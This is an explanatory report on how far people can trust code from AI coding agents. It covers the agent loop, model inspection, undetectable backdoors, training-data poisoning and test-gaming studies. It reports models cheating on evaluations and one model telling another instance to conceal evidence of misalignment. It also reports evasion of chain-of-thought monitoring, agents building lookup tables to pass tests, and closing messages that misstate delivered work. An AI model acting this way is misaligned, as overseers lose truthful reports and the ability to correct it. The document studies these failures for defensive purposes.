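# Trusting code written by AI agents when their behaviour cannot be fully verified

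## What is delegated, and what there is to trust

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges a programming task done. Programmers first used language models to finish lines and draft short functions. Many now hand over whole tasks. They describe what a program should do, leave the agent to work for minutes or hours, and get back finished code. Often nobody reads all of the code before it goes into use, and examining the model does not settle whether the code is sound. People accept it on partial evidence, much as they accept software from colleagues and suppliers. This raises the question of what evidence can justify accepting the code, and how much each kind establishes about it.

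Suppose the owner of a website asks an agent for a program that unpacks ZIP files uploaded by strangers. A ZIP file packs many files into one, usually compressed, and ends with a directory that lists the name, size and position of each. Programmers have done this small job thousands of times, but it is easy to get wrong because whoever makes the archive chooses every byte of it, including the file names. If the program doesn't check the names, an entry named `../../config` can be written two folders up and overwrite the site's settings.

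### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, controls which of the model's commands are allowed and carries them out. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* and Anthropic's *Agent loop* describe essentially the same cycle for the companies' coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. The harness includes the user's request in a set of instructions for the model. The model then produces either a tool call, such as a call to read a file or run a command, or a final response. After a tool call, the harness returns the result to the model and the cycle repeats.

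A run for the ZIP program might go like this. The model requests a list of the project's files, then the code that handles uploads. It writes an unpacking function and a few tests, and the harness runs the tests. One fails because a file name with an accent comes out garbled. The model edits the function, the harness reruns the tests, and they pass. The model then returns a closing message instead of another tool call, and the harness stops.

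The model itself decided that the work was finished. According to Anthropic's user guide *Loop engineering*, the loop in an ordinary session ends when Claude, the company's model, judges the task complete or needs more context. Any check by a person comes afterwards. The closing message may accurately report that all tests pass, but the same model chose the tests, and they could all pass without any of them including a hostile archive.

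Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, call the loop "easy to draw and hard to validate". The model has to pick the right next step, recognise when a tool's output is incomplete or hostile, and stop for the right reason. They study a configured system with four parts, S = (M, H, E, U): the model M, the harness H, the environment E in which the system acts, and the user or institution U that delegates authority. They cite SWE-agent, a research system that gives a model purpose-built commands for searching, editing and testing code. Its results indicate that the interface can change performance even when the model stays the same. A test result for "the model" is therefore usually a result for one model in one harness, and it is weaker evidence when either changes.

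### Assistance and delegation

When a programmer uses a model as an assistant, a person reads each suggestion before it takes effect. The early tools more or less forced this, since someone had to accept the proposed lines or copy them from a chat window into a file. When the programmer delegates a task to an agent, the agent may have edited forty files, run commands and installed a library before anyone looks. As a middle option, a harness can require approval before each command, but this preserves human review only if the person is still reading the requests after the fiftieth.

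Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the number of lines of code each of the company's engineers merged into the shared codebase per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. The number began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it for someone to copy and paste, and it climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Inc. Russia reports that in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, 20% of respondents said their work had moved from doing tasks themselves to managing several instances of Claude.

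Most figures on the scale of this delegation come from developers who sell the tools they are measuring. Anthropic reported in June that Claude had authored more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale puts Claude's share of code contributions in September above 90%, and the daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 average. No outside body vouches for these figures, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the US securities regulator has not passed judgment on the prospectus's accuracy. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*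 (2026) adds that the company does not define a "contribution" and acknowledges that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics.

The increase from 80% to 90% may be smaller than it looks, or there may have been no increase. The 80% counts lines merged to production. Anthropic explains in a footnote that its leaders had already put the share at 90% or more on a looser count that included scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier claim of this kind. The 45-fold rise is just as hard to compare with the June report, in which the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. An average can be much higher than the typical figure if a few people direct many agents. Anthropic said the 8-fold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

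AI generated 25% of new code at Google in 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Singh's *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says* quotes Pichai, the company's chief executive, as calling the code "AI-generated and approved by engineers". Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that by October he was calling the number "meaningless", because AI now influences every part of the code that Google touches. He instead said that in the four weeks after Google released its Gemini 4 Argon model, code submissions rose by 30% and rollbacks, in which engineers reverse an earlier submission, fell by a third. Rollbacks are a closer measure of quality, but they record only faults that somebody noticed, and four weeks is a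 short time to notice them. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* cautions that the figures do not show how much of the improvement AI caused.

EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that nobody has measured the share of code that AI generates across the industry. The closest figure it reports comes from a survey by Sonar, a vendor of code-checking tools. Respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

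These percentages don't measure delegation, because a line counts as AI-written whether a programmer read and accepted it from an autocomplete tool or no person has ever seen it. The figures do suggest that programmers will find it harder to read all the code they are responsible for. An engineer who wrote a hundred lines a day in 2024 would be responsible for 4,500 at 45 times the volume, and Anthropic was already describing human code review as a bottleneck when its multiple was 8.

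### The model, the process and the artifact

Someone who says "I trust this code" may mean that they trust the model, the process that produced the code, or the artifact. Trust in the model concerns how it behaves across many tasks and what its training has disposed it to do. The process includes the harness and its permissions, the instructions, the files and web pages the agent read, the libraries it fetched, the tests it ran and the people who approved the result. The artifact is whatever the agent hands over, whether source code, tests, configuration or a built program.

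Evidence about one of these carries over only partly to the others. A model with an excellent record can still copy a vulnerable routine out of an old library, and people can prove a sorting function correct without trusting the model that wrote it. From a complete record of the process, the website's owner can learn which model wrote the unpacker, from which request and on what day, but not whether the unpacker lets through an entry named `../../config`. The artifact has one advantage: it stays the same however many people examine it, whereas the model may write something different for the same request tomorrow, and its developer may replace it next month.

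Developers place some of their trust in the process around the model rather than in the model itself. Pichai told Kantrowitz, in the podcast interview *Sundar Pichai*, that work on alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend) still has "clear gaps", and that Google also monitors its models in real time and isolates them while they work. Zhu and Cai use the word "verifiable" only when evidence from outside the model's own report can establish success, compliance with the rules and important side effects. By that standard, they argue, a narrow coding agent that leaves behind tests and a list of its changes may be easier to verify than a stronger general model that clicks through someone's account. From the literature up to August 2026, they conclude that developers have documented agents' new powers to act more convincingly than the means to check, contain or undo what agents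 do.

### How the code can be wrong, and when it does harm

Some faults are honest mistakes. For example, the agent's unpacker rejects names containing `../` but not `..\`, which Windows also accepts. The gap is neither deliberate nor hidden, so a tester who knows the usual errors in unpackers has a fair chance of finding it.

Code can also pass a check without doing what was requested. If the agent's task counts as done once six sample archives unpack correctly, a program that recognises those six and mishandles all others meets the condition. Researchers call this reward hacking and have produced it in controlled experiments. Rerunning the six tests would give no further evidence that the program works, because it was written to pass them.

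Planted flaws are different because someone or something has chosen where to put them. An attacker can use prompt injection, leaving text in a file or web page that the agent reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction. An attacker can also tamper with a library or with the model's training data. The model itself might plant a flaw to pursue its own aims. How likely that is remains in dispute, but developers do not dismiss misconduct by models in general. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* quotes the first risk factor in the prospectus, which is that Anthropic's models have behaved in misaligned ways, "including by taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed". This legal disclosure covers past behaviour as well as future risk, but it gives no frequency and concerns harmful actions in general, not sabotaged code specifically.

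A planted flaw in the unpacker could be a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger. For example, a ZIP file can carry a free-text comment. The program could work perfectly until the comment contains a particular sixteen-character string, and then write files wherever the sender likes. Random testing would almost certainly not find the string.

These faults can look identical in the code. A missing check on file names may be an oversight, a shortcut that no test penalised, or sabotage disguised as an oversight. The same added line repairs it in every case, but the owner's next step depends on the cause. An oversight means similar places in the code need checking, a shortcut means the tests need replacing, and sabotage casts doubt on everything else from that source. Past failure rates help mainly with honest mistakes, since an adversary will target weak checks.

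An agent can do harm even when the artifact it delivers has no faults. While it works, the agent has whatever access the harness gives it, which may include a developer's files, network connection and passwords. It can delete a database or send a secret key to an outside address and still deliver a flawless unpacker. In the interview with Pichai, Kantrowitz raised incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken out of containment and Google's had accessed a site they should not have. A flaw in the unpacker does harm later, on the web server and with the server's access, when a stranger uploads an archive that triggers it. A sandbox (an environment that limits which files, network addresses and credentials a program can reach) around the agent does not protect the server from this, so the owner would have to build another one there. A flaw in the artifact can also do damage before release, because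 an agent that tests its code runs it.

### What the owner wants to know before release

The owner of the unpacker would like answers to at least these questions:

- Do ordinary archives unpack correctly, so that each file comes out byte for byte as it went in?
- Can any archive make the program write outside the destination folder, whether through names with `..` in them or through symbolic links, which are entries that point to another place on the disk?
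- Can any archive exhaust the server's disk, memory or time? The usual compression method can shrink repetitive data about a thousandfold, so an upload of 10 megabytes can unpack to 10 gigabytes.
- What happens with contradictory archives, for instance one that gives a file one name in the directory at the end and another just before the file's data?
- Does the program do anything else, such as open a network connection or respond to a trigger?
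- Did the program on the server come from the source code that the owner examined?

These questions, with their correct answers, would form a specification, which is a statement of what the program must do, written in prose, tests or logic. Testing the program on a good sample of archives largely settles the question about ordinary ones. It is much less useful for the questions containing "any", because a single exception is enough to change the answer and an attacker will look for one.

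Nobody can settle those questions by testing every possible upload. The smallest archive that holds one empty file with a one-letter name is 100 bytes long, and there are about 7 × 10²⁴⁰ strings of that length. Most are not valid archives, but strangers can upload those too. A computer testing a billion strings every second since the beginning of the universe would have tested about 4 × 10²⁶, and real uploads run to millions of bytes. Reasoning about all inputs at once avoids testing them individually, though Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure that decides such questions for every program. Even a proof about this one program covers only what the specification includes. If the owner never considered archives that expand a thousandfold, no check against the specification will catch them. The unpacker also depends on libraries, a compiler and an operating system, most of them far larger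 than it is, and each would need the same examination.

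## What inspecting the model can show

The owner of the ZIP unpacker could examine the model that wrote the program instead of the program itself. One model writes many thousands of programs, so a sound assessment of the model would help in judging all of them. Developers examine the model's behaviour on test tasks, the reasoning it writes down as it works, and the numbers inside the network while it computes. These methods have a record of catching things that inspecting the finished code would not have revealed.

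### What inspection has caught

In a behavioural evaluation, testers give a model tasks in a harness, record what it does and grade the record for broken rules as well as for results. In June the research organisation METR (2026) reported such an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the held-out tests, which the agent is not supposed to see. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Someone who saw only the scores would have counted both as ordinary successes.

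Developers run larger evaluations on their own models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, reports a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI has also found incidents by monitoring real work inside the company, and it shared some of them with METR. They included a model trying to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment.

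A model's written reasoning can explain actions that are otherwise ambiguous. Current models usually write intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. If an agent deletes a failing test, it may have found that the test was wrong, or it may have deleted the test just to remove the failure. The deletion looks the same in both cases, but a person or a second model may find the reason in the chain of thought. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that OpenAI has credited this kind of monitoring with helping its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour. Several OpenAI researchers also co-authored a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile".

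Evidence from a model's chain of thought is fragile because training can make it unreliable. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by mentioning it less. METR therefore counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company doesn't train against the chain of thought.

Interpretability means trying to work out what a network is doing from its internal activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes on. A common technique is to collect activations from two kinds of input, such as honest and dishonest answers, and fit a boundary between them. Researchers can then score new inputs by how far they lie along the direction across the boundary. Other tools search the network for a backdoor. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of them, Neural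 Cleanse, works on image classifiers. For each class, it computes the smallest change that would push images into that class, and it raises an alarm if one class needs an abnormally small change. This works well when the trigger is a small patch, and less well when the trigger is spread across the whole image.

This record provides little evidence about coding agents, because most of it comes from image classifiers in which researchers had planted the backdoor themselves. Building a gauge to detect when a model is deliberately writing a vulnerability would require examples of a model doing so, and examples produced on instruction may not resemble cases where a model does it without being told to.

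### Tests that the model can recognise

Every behavioural evaluation relies on the model acting the same way outside the test. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises it is being tested, may act differently. Coding evaluations contain many clues that they are tests, such as a repository with no history or a password left in an improbable place. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. Good behaviour in the test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour at work, although the observation doesn't show that Sol behaved better because it recognised a test.

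Replaying real tasks, as OpenAI did with its Codex simulation, probably removes some of the clues that the model is being tested. Testers can also search the chain of thought for remarks about being tested and exclude those runs, but this works only while the model writes such remarks.

OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes evaded monitoring in tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from such tests, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

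Future architectures may make models' reasoning even harder to read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that experts are alarmed by the use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing a word. Several were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until no readable reasoning remained. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

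Astra's flag count was half of Sol's, but Astra is also less monitorable, so some of the drop may come from missed violations. The number of flags is the number of violations multiplied by the share that monitors catch. Suppose Sol committed 20 violations in 1,000 tasks and the monitors caught 80% of them, giving 16 flags. Eight flags for Astra over the same number of tasks could then mean 10 violations with 80% caught, or 20 violations with 40% caught. OpenAI's monitors check the model's actions as well as its reasoning, and OpenAI's other evaluations also favoured Astra, so at least part of the improvement is probably real, though the flag count can't show how much.

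METR found the overt misbehaviour of the model Sol partly reassuring, because a company that catches crude cheating would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. Determining whether such models had improved or were hiding their faults would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary evaluation before release doesn't provide.

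### A score that depends on who catches the cheating

METR had set out to measure Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the size of the test at over 100 coding tasks, which take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. The result depended on what it did with those attempts:

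| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, though all three use the same recorded runs of the same model. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that provide most of the information, and the interval became too wide to use. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Even the lowest depends on how much cheating its reviewers detected, because any cheating they missed counted as a legitimate success. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can change how often a model cheats.

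The evaluation had limits as an independent check. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed and approved the post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information. METR advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The agent's own account

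Most users see only the agent's closing message, never an evaluation or a chain of thought. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review and engineering monograph, Jarmak (2026) reports on 1,750 runs across four models and 50 tasks. One model submitted work in all of its trials and resolved the task in 44% of them, as measured by an external test oracle.

A model's submission is evidence that it resolved the task only if the model submits less often when it fails. If it submits work every time and resolves 44% of tasks, the chance that a given task is resolved is 44% both before and after it submits. Users would learn more from an agent that sometimes admitted failure, but finding out how much more would require comparing its claims with an outside check.

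The closing message also repeats the errors in the code. A model that overlooks `..\` writes a flawed unpacker and then reports, as an honest mistake, that no file can escape the destination folder. Asking it "are you sure?" adds no evidence unless the model runs code to check. The model may also be concealing something, given the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR.

Jarmak's remedy is to let an agent's report move work only as far as "outcome ready", and to require independently observed evidence before marking the work complete. The owner can still use the report as an index to the harness's log. For example, if the agent reports running twelve tests and changing three files, the owner can look up both claims there.

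### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

Better tools might overcome many of these weaknesses. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some models can contain backdoors that no practical tool can detect, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

They consider a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier, such as one that approves or refuses loans. An honest company runs a training algorithm and delivers a classifier h. A dishonest one runs a different algorithm, which produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. With the key, the company can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ on which h̃ gives the opposite answer, so it could sell applicants small edits that guarantee a loan. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from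 h appreciably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

The strength of that guarantee depends on what the inspector may see. With black-box access, the inspector can only submit inputs and observe the answers. In this case the theorem covers every classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The dishonest company adds a component that reads part of each input as a message and part as a digital signature, and that takes over the output whenever the signature is valid. Only the holder of the secret key can make a valid signature, though anyone can check one. An inspector could therefore submit inputs for years without triggering the component, and even someone who had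 seen a hundred triggers could not make another. However, anyone who examines the weights can see the component.

White-box access gives the inspector the architecture, all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be undetectable under these conditions for only two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer of randomly generated weights. One uses the random Fourier features method, and its proof assumes that lattice problems are hard to solve, as does much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a random ReLU network, whose units output zero for any negative input.

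The ReLU version is easier to follow. In an honest network, each unit's weights are a random vector from the normal distribution N(0, I), which has variance 1 in every direction. The dishonest company instead draws them from N(0, I + θννᵀ), where ν is a secret direction of length 1 with only a few non-zero coordinates. This raises the variance along ν to 1 + θ and leaves it at 1 in every direction perpendicular to ν. To trigger the backdoor, the company adds a multiple of ν to the input, which widens the spread of the values that reach the units. Because the units set negative values to zero and keep positive ones, the sum of their outputs rises and can cross the threshold for the other answer.

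Anyone who knows ν can quickly confirm the backdoor by measuring the variance along ν, but anyone else has to find ν first. If ν has 1,000 coordinates, of which 30 are non-zero, there are about 2 × 10⁵⁷ possible sets of non-zero coordinates. Some methods are faster than trying every set, but researchers believe that no efficient method succeeds when θ is small enough. Finding ν is known as the sparse PCA problem. It is hard if finding a planted group of mutually connected points in a large random graph is hard, but nobody has proved that either problem is.

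The company can plant a backdoor while running the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, by tampering only with the random numbers. A customer who demanded proof that the training had followed the agreed procedure would therefore also need proof that the random numbers were genuine. Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rewrite any neural network so that it computes the same function but is left unchanged by gradient descent, the standard training method.

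The theorem rules out a universal detector for such backdoors, a procedure that could take any model from an untrusted source and certify it clean. It doesn't show how common these backdoors are, and its white-box part doesn't cover the large language models behind coding agents.

### Attempts to extend the theorem and to get round it

Researchers have since tried to bring the white-box result closer to models in use. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended it to any neural network that its developer obfuscates before release. Obfuscating a network means rewriting it so that it behaves identically but nobody can understand how it works. They also sketched a version for language models. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and the result does not apply if a buyer refuses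 obfuscated models.

Choudhary and colleagues claim the first such guarantee for practical architectures. They add a sparse signal to some of a trained image classifier's weights and hide it with random noise. On one standard image dataset, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time, and three existing detectors did little better than chance across the experiments. The proof compares the backdoored network with a copy of the original with similar noise added, not with the original. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that this noisy copy is no longer a naturally occurring model.

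Eggen and colleagues build their own attack with a standard interpretability tool. They fit a boundary between a network's activations for two classes, take the direction across it and amplify that direction in the weights. They argue that every trained classifier already contains such directions, so an attacker doesn't need to add foreign structure that an inspector might notice. They conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable but don't claim to have proved it.

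Defenders can also check each input as it arrives instead of trying to certify the model. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that this might help with a model that behaves well until it sees an opportunity, because the defender only needs to decide whether the current input is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game in which the attacker must alter a function so that it misbehaves on a randomly chosen trigger and almost nowhere else. An efficient defence exists if the function belongs to a class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. They also showed that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which is broad enough to include most practical computations.

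Another option is to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program P that adds numbers but is wrong on some inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, has P compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The random number cancels out, and P never receives the original question, so it can't give a wrong answer to that question in particular. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely. The paper proves similar results for cases where the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions. Nobody has shown that a coding request such as "write a safe unpacker" can be split into random questions in this way.

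A backdoor planted through training data alone has less protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. Training on those examples teaches the model to tell triggers from other inputs, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training procedure and recover the trigger rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's training fails as well. The same pattern held in experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where both sides succeeded with one kind of secret key and stayed at chance with a harder kind. However, recovering a rule from examples of its triggers is different from discovering that a model has a backdoor, and a defender who suspects nothing has no such examples.

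### How little poisoned data it takes

Language models are trained largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of its training data, which for a large model means an impractical amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption in a controlled experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

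The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then a few hundred random word fragments. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it without further training.

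The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. In separate experiments, the researchers planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They also poisoned the later training stage, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data.

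Souly and colleagues tested a trigger that makes a model produce gibberish, which is a crude target. They didn't try to make a model write a subtly vulnerable unpacker, which would require teaching it something much more specific. The models behind today's coding agents are also probably much larger than 13 billion parameters and go through far more training after the first stage. Still, the finding means we can't assume that the sheer volume of clean data protects a large model.

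### From the model to the code

Even if, contrary to these results, an inspector could certify a model as free of backdoors and bad intentions, the model could still write the unpacker that lets `..\` through. Its chain of thought and activations would show no sign of deceit and its closing message would be sincere, but the website would be just as open to attack. Evidence about a model's dispositions is relevant to sabotage and reward hacking, but hardly at all to honest mistakes.

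A model that nobody understands, or even one with a backdoor, can still write a correct program. A backdoor can affect the code only if its trigger appears in something the model reads during the task. Even then, any sabotage of the unpacker has to be in its source code, which people can read, run and reason about. The signature trick that defeats black-box testing of a classifier would look very odd in a hundred-line unpacker, because unpacking doesn't require verifying signatures on ZIP comments. A missing check on file names would be harder to spot, but people can find it without forming an opinion about the model.

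Knowledge of the model is more useful while the agent is still working. A record of cheating on held-out tests is a reason to keep the tests out of the agent's reach, and a record of concealment is a reason to do the same with the logs.

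## Passing tests

The owner of the unpacker can also learn about the program by running it. A test consists of an input, a run of the program on that input, and a test oracle, which is whatever determines if the output is right. One test might give the unpacker an archive of three photos and compare the unpacked files with the originals, byte for byte. If the test passes, the program handled that archive correctly, as far as the oracle can detect. This doesn't prove anything about how the program would handle an archive of four photos.

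People infer from passing tests that code also works on untested inputs, usually with good reason. Code that unpacks three photos correctly almost always unpacks four, because a general loop is easier to write than code for exactly three. Tests sample the program's behaviour, and the sample supports a wider conclusion as long as nobody fitted the program to it. But a coding agent normally does fit the program to its tests, because it keeps editing the code until they pass. Its developer may also have rewarded it for passing tests during training.

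*ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 benchmark, measured the crudest form of cheating on tests. It altered the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradicted the written request. No program could then both follow the request and pass, so every pass was cheating, and leading models of the time often passed. Studies from 2026 examine tasks with sound tests, which a program can pass while following the request.

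### Features that work separately but not together

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 programming tasks in a controlled experiment. The smallest task was a parser for the JSON data format, about 1,500 lines long in the researchers' reference program, and the largest was an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which exercised one feature at a time. The researchers held back a second set of tests that combined the features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups separately, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The held-out tests add no requirements to the specification, and the reference programs pass both sets.

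The researchers measured the difference between the two scores:

Δ = s_val − s_test

Here s_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes and s_test is the share of held-out tests. A program that passes every visible test and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 40 percentage points.

Across about 2,000 runs with Codex, Claude Code and the open-source harness OpenCode, strong and weak models alike scored close to the maximum on visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between the two scores, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The trend is therefore a reason to distrust visible tests more on larger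 projects, but it can't predict the gap on any particular one.

The most blatant case came from a task to write a C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, an established compiler, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" just looked up each input in the table, and it passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. The search procedure around the agent favoured candidates with high scores on the visible tests, so it selected the table.

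Zhao and colleagues treat every positive gap between visible and held-out test scores as reward hacking, but they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had written separate pieces of code that couldn't work together. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. The researchers say this agent was not deliberately gaming the tests.

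An agent can score lower on held-out tests than on visible ones even if the visible tests have no influence on it, because combining features is harder than getting each one to work. Suppose an agent gets each feature right 90% of the time, independently, and each visible test needs one feature while each held-out test needs three. The agent would pass 90% of the visible tests and 0.9³, or about 73%, of the held-out tests, a gap of 17 points.

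Several of the findings fit this explanation. Weaker models had larger gaps, as we'd expect if they found the combinations harder. A tendency to cheat needn't decline with ability, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR caught cheating most often, was a strong model. When the researchers added combined tests to the visible set, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests the agent could do the work but had lacked the feedback. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks.

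An earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix, gives better evidence that optimisation itself widens the gap. Agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors and were scored on each program's speed in isolation. The researchers then checked whether a full workload ran faster with the new program in it. The success rate on the score was 26.4 points higher than on full workloads after 10 rounds of optimisation, and 57.8 points higher after 100. A gap caused by ordinary incompleteness should shrink with more work, although some of these speed-ups may have been real but too small to matter in a full workload.

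The owner shouldn't release the program in either case, since the visible score overstates what it can do. But the remedy depends on the cause, because hiding tests from the agent makes gaming harder but doesn't help a model that can't write the program.

### A perfect score for the wrong artifact

One way to separate the two explanations is to give some agents the same task without tests. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) reports a controlled experiment at Microsoft that did this with a single task. The experiment ran Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot harness. The agents had to rebuild an interactive data table for web pages in a different programming framework and deliver it as a library, a set of parts that other programmers can use in their own pages. The existing table served as the specification, so the agents had no ambiguous prose to misread.

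The researchers had 222 tests that operated the table in a browser and compared its behaviour with the original's. In six runs the agents had no access to the tests. In the other twelve, the agents could run the tests and see each test's name and result, but not its code.

| Access to the tests | Runs | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs with library parts unused or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 148 to 189 | 0 |
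| Available, and the agent ran them | 11 | 221 or 222 | 7 |
| Available, but the agent never ran them | 1 | 161 | 0 |

Tests can only operate a library through a page that uses it, so the agents that ran the tests also built a demonstration page. In seven runs, the agent put some of the tested behaviour, such as sorting or selecting rows, directly into that page, and the corresponding parts of the library were missing or unused. The instructions had asked for reusable parts and warned against building a single large demo. One agent delivered a 1,758-line application file with no library, but its closing message listed library parts and reported 222 passes.

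To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the libraries and ran the tests again. A library from GPT-5.5 and one from Claude both had perfect scores, but only the Claude library had working code for resizing columns. After they disabled the resizing code, all 29 resizing tests still passed for the GPT-5.5 library, while 12 of the 29 failed for the Claude library.

The experiment shows that this can happen with sound tests and explicit instructions. It covered only one task, with three runs per combination of model and condition, so it can't show how often this happens elsewhere. GPT-5.5 left library parts unused or missing in five of its six runs with tests available, and Claude did so in two of six. Ma and colleagues don't call the behaviour reward hacking, because the tests had no flaw to exploit. It does fit the broader definition, since the agents passed the tests without delivering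 what the task required.

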